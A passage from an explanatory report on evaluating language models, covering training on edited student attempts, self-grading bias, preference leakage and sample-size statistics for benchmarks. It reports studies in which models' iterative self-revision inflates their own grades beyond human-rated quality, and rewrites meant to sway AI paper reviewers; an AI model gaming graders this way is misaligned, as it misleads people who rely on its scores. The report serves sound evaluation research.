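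Work from 2026 mostly supports training a model on corrections of its own attempts. *PIVOT* (2026) argues that a stronger model's full solutions, even correct ones, can be hard for a weaker model to imitate because they look so unlike anything it would write. In *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher model's corrections continued from the student's own attempts, and training on them substantially outperformed conventional fine-tuning on reasoning and agent tasks. The advantage can be small, though. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), student models that handle images and text scored 1.2 points higher when they learned from teachers' feedback on the students' own responses than when they learned from responses the teachers had written in advance.

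*Edit, Don't Imitate* (Ye, Deng and colleagues, 2026) takes minimal revision furthest. The teacher model is given a wrong solution to a geometry problem and told to correct it with the smallest possible edits, but instead of having it write the revision, the method measures the probability it assigns to each token the student wrote. Training targets only the tokens to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student did, about 2% of each wrong solution. A small model that solved 32% of the problems before training solved 55% afterwards, against 49% with a similar method that used every token. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting tokens, because the minimal-edit teacher also saw a correct solution and the student received extra training on its successful attempts. With a copy of the small model as the teacher, the student still reached 50%, so a stronger model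 isn't always necessary.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, had a model edit a student's reasoning on questions that require combining several facts. They trained Qwen3-8B on the edited reasoning and compared it with versions trained on the unedited reasoning or on the answers alone:

| Training data | Same benchmark as the training questions | A different benchmark |
|---|---|---|
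| None | 34.2% | 51.6% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% |
| The student's own correct reasoning | 42.6% | 52.1% |
| Edited reasoning | 58.4% | 68.6% |

On the original benchmark, editing was about 2 points better than training on answers alone, which is within the noise for 1,000 test questions. The gain of nearly 21 points on the other benchmark is far too large to be noise. The comparison doesn't include training on reasoning that the stronger model wrote from scratch, so it shows that editing helps but not that it works better than this obvious alternative.

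Anchoring can still spoil training data. If Qwen's revision of the prime-counting answer became a training pair, both the preferred and the rejected solution would end in 10. Li, Shi and colleagues guard against this by using questions with known answers. When the student's attempt is wrong, they give the editing model the correct answer as a target. The edited reasoning can enter the training set only if a frozen copy of the student reaches that answer from it. Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so someone has to check those revisions another way.

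## What happens when one model both revises and grades?

A model that grades its own revisions can give them steadily higher scores even when human readers see little or no improvement. Older models did this most clearly when the grader could see the conversation that had produced the revisions. Part of the problem is weak grading in general, because graders also miss many of the same mistakes in other models' work. The newer GPT-5.5 did not inflate its scores for its own rewrites of research papers. Grading in a fresh conversation and using an unrelated grader both reduce the risk, but confirming that a gain is real requires human labels on the revised text.

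### Deserved and undeserved preference

A model that revises an output fixes the faults it can detect. If the same model then grades the result, the remaining faults are mostly ones it can't detect, so the score can rise much more than the quality.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 translates a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. Its first translation has "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and a human rater and GPT-4 each deduct 11 points for errors. After two revisions, the translation has "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human rater still deducts 11 points, but GPT-4 deducts none.

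A high score for the grader's own work isn't proof of bias, since the work may be good. The preference is deserved when the grader's own text really is better and undeserved when it isn't. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two with a formula. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the grader's own answer is truly better, d the probability that it picks its own answer in those cases, and u the probability that it picks its own answer when that answer is worse. Then:

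bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − d)

Suppose the grader's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons (a), and the grader picks it 90% of the time when it is better (d) and 40% of the time when it is worse (u). The grader then picks its own answer in 70% of all comparisons, which is 10 percentage points too often. Picking its own answer when it is worse adds 16 points, and rejecting it when it is better subtracts 6.

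Measuring u requires trusted labels. *Pride and Prejudice* used human ratings and automatic measures, while *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared each grader's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for true quality. Even with such labels, a high u could mean either that the grader is biased toward its own text or that it is bad at judging answers to that question, whoever wrote them.

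Roytburg and colleagues use a control to separate self-preference from poor judgement. They take a question on which the grader's own answer lost to a competitor's, and find another model whose answer to the same question also lost. The grader then compares this other losing answer with the competitor's answer. If it picks the other model's losing answer as often as it picked its own, the problem is poor judgement. Only the extra times it picks its own answer count as self-preference.

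When the control was applied to four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded it, and about half of the tests no longer showed a statistically significant effect. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own weaker summaries about 20 points less often than other models' weaker summaries.

The average hides a pattern, though. On MMLU, the excess was larger for larger models:

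| Grader | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer* | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |

*Calculated from the other two columns.

Larger models also make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer to defend. Qwen 2.5 72B gave only 50 wrong answers in this test, compared with 173 for the 3B version. All of these models are old, and the results don't show whether the trend continues in current ones.

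A grader can also give its own model an unfair advantage without any excess in this sense. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and one of them grades both. It accepts every right answer, catches 90% of wrong answers to questions it can solve, and catches 50% of wrong answers to questions it can't. All of its own mistakes are on questions it can't solve, so it accepts half of them and gives itself a score of 90%. If the other model makes half of its mistakes on questions the grader can solve, it gets 86%. The grader's own model gains this four-point lead even though the grader treats equally wrong answers to the same question alike. The control removes the advantage by comparing answers to the same questions, but an ordinary benchmark score includes it.

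### Scores under repeated revision

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of score inflation. GPT-3.5 edited 23 human-written college application essays five times each. In every round, one copy of the model graded the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. Both copies had the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style.

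Three people with a background in the humanities scored each essay using that rubric, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. A third copy of GPT-3.5 also graded each essay separately, without seeing the earlier dialogue.

The grader in the dialogue and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After that, the grader's scores rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which the human raters also saw continuing improvement.

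The copy outside the dialogue stayed close to the human scores. Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the grader came to exploit the same misreadings of the rubric. That can't be the whole explanation, because the outside copy was the same model and would share any fixed blind spots, so seeing the dialogue evidently mattered. A grader that has just asked for changes may give credit for them whether or not they help.

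Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the dialogue the writer and the grader could see. The grader's scores were inflated when both saw one earlier round, and more inflated when both saw three. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap between the grader's scores and human scores was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each setting, the test could have missed a moderate gap. With GPT-4, the inflation was weaker and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

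Xu, Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation, mathematics and writing sentences from a list of required words. Six models revised their own work for up to ten rounds. To check the translation results, a graduate student rated 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from three of the models before and after the ten rounds. On a scale that deducts up to 25 points for errors, GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points on average and its last by 14.6. Gemini's overrating grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student's ratings did not measurably improve for any of the three models.

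The revisions made the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure, so a higher score from a grader that rewards readable English would be partly justified. But the revisions don't give readers a better account of what happened to the mice.

The procedure itself can also inflate scores. Xu, Zhu and colleagues kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Suppose a grader has no bias, but its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, and ten revisions leave the true quality unchanged. Keeping the highest-scoring of the eleven versions raises the expected score by about 1.6 points. The same thing happens when a model writes many answers and picks the one it scores highest. LLaMA 2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points, and its pick from 32 translations by 20.9 points. Grading the chosen version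 again removes the inflation caused by random variation, but not a consistent bias.

This selection effect can't explain the essay results, because Pan and colleagues carried every new version forward whatever its score.

### AI reviewers and rewritten papers

Newer models behave differently, at least on research papers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They instructed the models to keep the scientific content the same but present the work more favourably, for example by stating its novelty more confidently and emphasising its strongest results. Five models then reviewed the originals and rewrites without knowing which was which. The strict version of the review prompt included an instruction not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific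 assessment.

GPT-5.5 was both a rewriter and a reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5 comes from the same company as Opus, and GPT-5 mini from the same company as GPT-5.5. The table gives the average change in the overall rating, on a scale that runs up to 10:

| Reviewer | GPT-5.5 rewrites, standard prompt | GPT-5.5 rewrites, strict prompt | Opus rewrites, standard prompt | Opus rewrites, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
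| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.12 | +0.28 | +0.47 | +0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.06 | −0.01 | +0.23 | +0.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.46 | +0.34 |

GPT-5.5 showed no sign of inflating scores for its own rewrites. It gave them practically the same scores as the originals and scored Opus's rewrites higher. Models also didn't reliably favor rewrites by another model from the same company. Sonnet raised its scores for Opus's rewrites by less than the average reviewer did.

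A weaker form of self-preference is harder to rule out. GPT-5.5 favoured Opus's rewrites over its own by 0.10 points with the standard prompt and 0.23 with the strict one, while the other four reviewers favoured them by 0.31 and 0.46 on average. GPT-5.5 may have scored its own rewrites slightly more generously than the other reviewers did. However, its scores also changed less than most reviewers' in response to rewriting of any kind, which could explain the smaller gaps.

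In another part of the study, closer to the essay experiment, each rewriter reviewed its own rewritten paper and then used that review to revise the paper again. GPT-5.5 scored the papers it had revised this way slightly below the originals, by 0.07 points with the standard prompt and 0.03 with the strict one. The share of papers it rated 6 or higher, roughly a weak acceptance, fell by about seven percentage points. GPT-5.5 is much stronger than the GPT-3.5 model used in the essay experiment, and it revised from feedback only once and graded the finished paper without seeing the dialogue. Any of these differences could explain the result.

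Repeated rewriting still raised scores in some cases. Averaged over the five reviewers, Opus's rewrites raised scores by 0.29 points after one round and 0.41 after two with the standard prompt, and by 0.46 and 0.62 with the strict one. A third round added little. Li, Wang and colleagues don't report human ratings of the rewrites, so some of the gain may reflect better exposition. But the rewrites were supposed to leave the science unchanged, so higher ratings for scientific merit would be hard to justify.

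The change in a paper's score after a rewrite depended more on its starting score than on human opinion of the paper. Papers that a reviewer had first rated between 1 and 3 gained 1.42 points on average after one rewrite, while those first rated 8 or higher lost 0.88. Part of this pattern is probably regression to the mean. A developer who revises and regrades only the outputs with low scores will therefore see an improvement even if the revisions do nothing.

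### Training links between grader and evaluated model

A grader can favour a model trained on the grader's outputs, even if the grader wrote none of the text it is grading. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe three links between the model that generates training data and the grader. The two models may be the same, one may have been made by further training the other, or both may belong to the same family. If a developer trains a small model on GPT's revisions and then has GPT grade the small model, the link is of the first kind.

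To measure the effect, researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then compared the students in pairs on two chat benchmarks. The two models that had supplied a pair's training data graded that pair.

The preference leakage score measures how much each grader favours its own student. For each student, we calculate the percentage by which the related grader's win rate exceeds the average of the two graders' win rates. The score is the mean of these percentages for the two students. If each grader gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, the score is 20%.

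| Generators and graders | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

At a score of 23.6%, changing the grader could move a student's win rate in an even contest from about 38% to 62%, which is more than enough to reverse a ranking. The effect grew with the share of training data that came from the related model and was largest for the smallest students. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up repeated surface features such as formatting.

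Both large effects involve Gemini, while GPT-4o and Llama hardly differed. The score compares two graders with each other, so a low value may mean only that they have similar preferences. It also doesn't show which grader is closer to human opinion when they disagree, which would require human labels.

These links are hard to discover from outside because most developers don't disclose their training data. The effect was also strongest on subjective questions, which have no known answers to check a grader against.

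### A revision as a reference

Having one model revise and grade can also make grading more accurate. *RevisEval*, the method from section 1, uses the revision only as a reference for grading the original answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 in both roles and measured how often its choices matched human preferences on three benchmarks:

| Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar | Average |
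|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4's own fresh answer | 81.5% | 67.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4's revision of an answer under test | 83.0% | 72.9% | 79.0% | 78.1% |

The fresh answer is a control for the effect of having any reference at all, which accounts for 1.5 of the 3.2 points gained. Using a revision as the reference adds the other 1.7. The revision helps most where many different answers are acceptable. On AlpacaFarm, a fresh answer made grading worse, probably because GPT-4 penalised good answers for differing from its own. A revision stays close to the original, so the differences are more likely to reflect faults in the original.

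On LLMBar, which includes answers designed to mislead graders, the fresh answer did slightly better. Revisers tend to keep mistakes from the drafts they read, so a misleading answer may also introduce errors into the reference that GPT-4 builds from it.

This use avoids the circularity because nobody scores the revision. If GPT-4 overrates its own changes, the original looks worse by comparison, which doesn't make the method appear better. Zhang and colleagues also judged success by agreement with people instead of by GPT-4's scores, so a bad revision would lower the measured accuracy.

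A model that both revises and grades can still miss the same error twice. If GPT-4 overlooks a false claim when revising, the claim stays in the reference and then seems to confirm the original. Different models can also do the revising and grading. A Llama 3.1 8B grader trained for the task matched human preferences 59.9% of the time without a reference, 65.9% with Llama's own revisions as references and 70.4% with GPT-4's.

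### Which remedies work?

Grading in a separate conversation costs almost nothing and would have prevented most of the inflation in the GPT-3.5 essays, but it isn't sufficient by itself. In the experiments by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, the model was given only the latest output or feedback at each step, not the full history, and its overrating still grew. Keeping only higher-scoring versions may explain part of that growth, so the final grade should come from a new call that wasn't used to choose the text.

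Using a grader from another model family removes direct self-preference, but the new grader may still give high scores to the same traits. In the study of research papers, when both graders used the strict prompt, Gemini raised its scores for Opus's rewrites far more than Sonnet did, even though Sonnet is from the same family as Opus. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies but hardly differed in which students they preferred. If a grader can't judge the question, an unrelated grader of the same ability may do no better, and a stronger grader or a reliable reference answer would be more useful.

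Hiding the author's name from the grader is sensible but gives weak protection, because the style of the text remains. Pan and colleagues didn't tell the grader that a language model was editing the essays, and the grader still inflated their scores. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase translations from another system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. The paraphrases were less accurate, but all three models scored them more generously, relative to their actual quality, than the originals. Paraphrasing a text to remove a model's style could reduce this effect, but it may also change the quality that the grader is supposed to measure.

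Changing the grader's instructions has mixed results. The strict review prompt lowered ratings of rewritten papers by 1.36 points on average, but it didn't consistently reduce the effect of rewriting. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking graders to reason before giving a verdict reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others.

Accurate outside feedback can improve the text as well as the scores. Xu, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 error reports from a separate system that could see a correct translation. The reports listed the type, location and severity of each error, but not its correction. After two revisions, GPT-4's translation had the mice, their age and their recovery right, and the human rater deducted only one point. Most open-ended tasks have no correct version on which to base such reports.

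For those tasks, people need to check the revised text. In the essay experiment, GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave similar scores to the original essays, and the error appeared only after the model had edited them, so a check on unrevised outputs would have missed it.

A useful check is to have people rate a random sample of outputs before and after revision, without knowing which version they are reading. If the grader's average score rises by 1.0 point on 100 outputs and the human average rises by 0.2, the inflation is 0.8 points. If the difference between the two changes has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across outputs, the inflation estimate has a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.1. The raters should score accuracy separately from fluency, and they need the source or enough expertise to notice factual errors in fluent text, such as "rats" where it should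 say "mice".

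## How much does a random subset of test items show?

A random subset of 100 items measures a model's score to within about 9 points. This can distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but not two models with similar scores. Detecting a gap of a few points usually takes around a thousand items, even when both models answer the same ones. Small subsets are especially unreliable for ruling out rare failures and for picking the best of many systems. The calculations below leave out the errors that real graders add.

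### The margin on a single score

If a model gets 70% of 100 items right, the formula in section 1 gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points, and a 95% margin of error of 9.0 points. With 1,000 items, the margin is 2.8 points.

| Score | 100 items | 300 items | 1,000 items | 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±9.8 points | ±5.7 | ±3.1 | ±1.8 |
| 70% | ±9.0 points | ±5.2 | ±2.8 | ±1.6 |
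| 90% | ±5.9 points | ±3.4 | ±1.9 | ±1.1 |

The margin of error is narrower for high scores, but it is large compared with the error rate. A model that scores 90% on 100 items could have a true error rate of 4% or 16%.

If items can earn partial credit, the standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that using the formula for right-or-wrong items here tends to overstate the error. For example, if rubric scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on 100 items is 4.9 points, whatever the average score.

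### The benchmark and the wider task

Suppose researchers run 500 randomly chosen items from a benchmark of 1,000, and the model scores 70%. The formula gives a margin of 4.0 points. But if they only want to predict the score on the full test set, they already know half of the results. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the standard error by:

√((N − n)/(N − 1))

Here N is the size of the full test set and n is the size of the subset. The correction reduces the margin to 2.8 points. It makes little difference for small subsets, cutting the margin by only about 5% when a tenth of the items are run.

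The correction doesn't apply to a claim about the wider task, such as how well the model answers chemistry questions in general. The benchmark is itself a sample of possible questions, so the margin for that claim is still 4.0 points with 500 items and 2.8 points with all 1,000. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the benchmark's own items and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy on the wider task. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

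Even the wider margin understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the benchmark were a random sample of the task. Benchmark authors usually pick questions that are convenient to write and check.

The finite-population correction accounts only for the error from choosing a subset of items. A model's answers also vary between runs, so one run of the full test set still only estimates the model's benchmark accuracy.

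### Two models on the same items

In a paired comparison, each item counts as +1 if only model A gets it right, −1 if only model B does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The average of these values is the gap between the two scores, δ. Their squares are 1 on every item where the models differ and 0 elsewhere, so the average square is the share of differing items, d. The variance of a set of values is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives:

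standard error of the gap = √((d − δ²)/n)

Suppose model A alone solves 12% of the items and model B alone solves 8%, so the models differ on 20% of items and A leads by 4 points. With 1,000 items, the standard error of the gap is √((0.20 − 0.0016)/1,000), or 1.4 points, and the margin of error is 2.8 points. If each model had answered a separate set of 1,000 items, with A scoring 72% and B 68%, the margin of error would be 4.0 points.

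Checking whether two models' error bars overlap is therefore a poor test of whether the models differ. In this example the separate intervals overlap, running from about 69% to 75% and from 65% to 71%, but the paired interval for the gap runs from 1.2 to 6.8 points and excludes zero.

Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Miller describes the gain in precision as free, since it takes no extra model calls. Pairing requires each model's result on each item, so others can't make the more precise comparison if developers publish only total scores.

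### How many items detect a gap?

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a true difference of a given size. For 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a paired comparison needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided false-positive rate of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a true gap of 4 points when the two models' results differ on 20% of items takes 7.85 × 0.1984/0.0016, or about 970 items. Testing each model on separate items would take about 2,060 items per model.

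| True gap | 10% of items differ | 20% differ | 30% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 items | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 4 points | 480 items | 970 | 1,460 |
| 8 points | 110 items | 240 | 360 |

Researchers can estimate the share of differing items from a small pilot or from earlier results for similar models.

The formula also works for pairwise grading without ties, where the models differ on every item. In the example from section 1, model B won 46 of 80 comparisons (57.5%), so its win rate was 15 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Detecting a true win rate of 57.5% would take about 340 questions.

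On 100 items, the chance of detecting the 4-point gap is only about 15%. The measured gap would have to be at least 8.7 points to be significant, more than twice the true gap, so a significant result from a small test usually exaggerates the difference. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the models are equal. If the models score differently on 20% of items, a measured gap of zero on 100 items is compatible with a true gap of almost 9 points in either direction.

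Tests of this size have long been common. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, cites a 2020 study by Card and colleagues. They found that standard test sets in language research were too small to reliably detect many of the differences that papers reported as significant.

### Rare failures

Safety claims often concern failures that should almost never happen, such as giving instructions for a weapon. If a model's true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n random items is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures. That rate is 3.0% for 100 items, and 3/n is a good approximation.

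| Items with no failures | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A service that handles a million requests a day would fail on 1,000 of them at a failure rate of 0.1%. One failure in the 100 items would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 3.0% to about 4.7%.

A random subset can miss failures that the full test set would reveal. If 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 items trigger a failure, a random subset of 100 misses all 10 about 35% of the time. Running the same 100 prompts 30 times can also miss failures that 3,000 different prompts would reveal, because a failure may depend on wording that none of the 100 contains.

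Showing that a fix works is difficult too. Suppose a developer reduces the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Detecting the improvement with 80% power takes about 2,300 items if the two versions fail independently of each other. If the new version fails only on items that the old one also failed, about 780 are enough.

All of these figures are valid only if the test items are a random sample of the requests the model will receive. Attackers choose prompts they expect to work, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence that a model can resist attacks.

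### Intervals for small samples

The usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution. It also uses the measured score to estimate the standard error. Both the normal approximation and the estimated standard error can be badly wrong with few items, especially when the score is close to 0 or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

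The Wilson interval instead includes every true accuracy that could plausibly have produced the observed score, with the standard error calculated separately for each one. If a model's true accuracy is 84%, its score on 20 items has a standard error of 8.2 points. A perfect score is 16 points, or 1.96 standard errors, above 84%, so 84% is the lowest accuracy in the interval.

A simple Bayesian method gives almost the same intervals. It first treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates those probabilities using the results and gives the range that holds the middle 95% of the probability.

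| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 50% to 90% | 48% to 85% | 48% to 85% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 items to measure how often different types of interval contain a model's true score. The simulated models had true accuracies anywhere from 0 to 100%. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated rates at every test size.

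Arawjo ran similar simulations but included more cases with very high or very low accuracy, where the usual interval does worse. That interval contained the true score 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% of the time with 100. The Wilson interval contained it about 95% of the time at both sizes, and at least 91% of the time in every scenario.

Both studies also advise against the bootstrap for small tests. This popular method draws many new samples from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the score varies between them. It can't represent outcomes missing from the original sample. For example, if a model gets all 20 items right, every new sample will also have a perfect score.

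The two studies disagree about paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues found that only Bayesian intervals were reliable in small samples, but Arawjo recommends a non-Bayesian method, the Bonett-Price interval, for right-or-wrong items. This method adds two imaginary items to the data, one that only model A solves and one that only model B solves, and then applies the usual paired formula.

The imaginary items in the Bonett-Price interval matter most when the models differ on few real ones. Suppose A alone solves 4 of 20 items and B alone solves none. The usual interval for the gap runs from 2 to 38 points, which suggests A is better. But if the models were equally good, all four differences would favour the same model one time in eight. The Bonett-Price interval runs from −2 to 39 points and includes zero.

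In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett-Price interval contained the true gap at least 91.7% of the time in every scenario, and the paired Bayesian interval of Bowyer and colleagues did so at least 89.0% of the time. Each of these minimums comes from 300 simulated datasets and has a standard error of almost 2 points, so the difference could be chance. The Bonett-Price interval produced fewer false positives (1.2% against 2.3%) but detected slightly fewer real differences (20% against 24%). Both false-positive rates are well below the 5% limit, so either method is acceptable for a small test.

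Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian interval gets worse above about 125 items. This is probably because the method draws 10,000 candidate values at random and weights them by how well they fit the data. As the number of items grows, fewer candidates fit well, so the interval depends on only a few of them.

The design of the simulations explains part of the disagreement. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that their Bayesian method assumes, which nearly guarantees that its intervals are right on average. They also compared it mainly with the usual formula and the bootstrap. Their results are good evidence against those two methods, but Arawjo's results show that other non-Bayesian methods work well.

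### Picking the best of eight prompts

Arawjo gives an example in which a developer chooses among eight prompts for a small model that categorizes customer-support tickets. The model ran every prompt on 120 tickets with known answers, so the best prompt on the full set was known. Arawjo then repeatedly drew 20 tickets at random to see what a developer with only those 20 would conclude.

The prompt with the highest score was not the best one 43% of the time, though some of these wrong choices were nearly as good. Such errors are unsurprising because each score has a standard error of about 11 points. In one draw, two prompts tied for first with 65%, each with a Wilson interval of 43% to 82%.

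With 20 tickets, Bonett-Price intervals adjusted for the number of comparisons ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws. With 80 tickets, they did so in 97% of draws and also ruled out about two of the other seven prompts. They never ruled out the best prompt in 1,500 draws. A developer would probably need more than 80 new tickets to do as well, because 80 tickets are two thirds of the full set and so match its results more closely than a new sample would.

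Luck inflates the highest score when several prompts are compared, as it did when a model kept only its highest-scoring revision. Suppose all eight prompts had a true accuracy of 55%. On 20 items, the highest of eight independent scores would average about 71%, or 1.42 standard errors above the true accuracy. Testing every prompt on the same items reduces this bias, because an easy set of items raises all the scores together. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the highest would average about 66%.

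The upward bias in the winner's score is smaller when one system is clearly better, and it shrinks as the number of items grows. It increases with the number of systems, so a developer who tries 40 prompts should expect a more inflated winning score than one who tries 8. Testing the winner on new items gives an unbiased score. A developer who can't get new items can split the existing ones in half, use one half to choose the winner and report its score on the other.

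### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing each pair of eight prompts takes 28 comparisons. If all the prompts were equally good and each comparison had a 5% false-positive rate, there would be 1.4 false positives on average.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.18% for each of the 28. The Šidák correction, which uses 1 − 0.95^(1/28), is slightly less strict. With either correction, the margin grows from 1.96 to about 3.1 standard errors, and reaching 80% power takes about twice as many items. Detecting the 4-point gap would take about 1,940 items instead of 970.

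Making fewer comparisons reduces the number of test items needed. If the developer chooses one prompt as a baseline before seeing any results and compares the other seven only with it, the test needs about 1.6 times as many items as a single comparison.

Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni but gives the same protection. It sorts the results from strongest to weakest, tests the first against 5%/28, the second against 5%/27 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences. It allows more false positives than Holm's method, but can be suitable for choosing candidates to test again. *evalci* applies either method to every pair of models, so that users can't correct only for the comparisons they decide to report.

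For tests with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for intervals, but no correction can make an unsuitable type of interval reliable. In the ticket example, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed the true difference about 90% of the time, even with the Šidák correction. With Bonett-Price intervals this happened 0.6% of the time, well below the 5% limit. Intervals this conservative are one reason why 20 tickets showed so little.

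### Clustered items

All the formulas so far assume that items are independent, but many benchmarks contain clusters of related items, such as several questions about one passage. If a model misinterprets the passage, it may get all of those questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages.

When test items come in clusters of m and results within a cluster have a correlation of r, the variance of the score is about 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the items were independent. Miller measured this effect using Anthropic's models on the reading comprehension benchmarks DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

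| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Increase in standard error | Equivalent independent questions* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | 2,890 |

*Calculated from the other columns.

Ignoring clusters can create false positives. In a hypothetical example from Miller, two models differ by 2.7 points on MGSM. If all 2,500 questions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.0 points, and the difference would be significant. Accounting for the clusters raises the standard error to 1.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

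A subset should therefore spread its items over as many clusters as possible. For a model that scores 75% on MGSM, 250 questions from 250 different problems give a standard error of about 2.7 points. Using 25 problems in all ten languages also makes 250 questions, but the standard error rises to about 5.1 points.

With few clusters, even the corrected standard error is too small. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that estimates how much difficulty varies between clusters gave reliable intervals. Here too, however, they simulated the data from that same model.

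Reported standard errors may often be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, who found that typical evaluation software produces standard errors 40 to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a 95% interval would contain the true value only about 57 to 76% of the time.

### More items or more runs?

Repeated runs reduce only one of the two sources of chance error. If the model answers each of n items K times, the variance of its average score is:

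(variance between items + variance within items/K)/n

Scores vary between items because some questions are harder than others, and within items because the model gives different answers to the same question. Adding items reduces both kinds of variance, but adding runs reduces only the variance within items.

Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across items. The variance within items is then twice the variance between them, which is favourable to repeated runs. New items still do better for the same number of model calls:

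| Model calls | Variance left with repeated runs | Variance left with new items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 67% | 50% |
| 4 times as many | 50% | 25% |
| 6 times as many | 44% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 0% |

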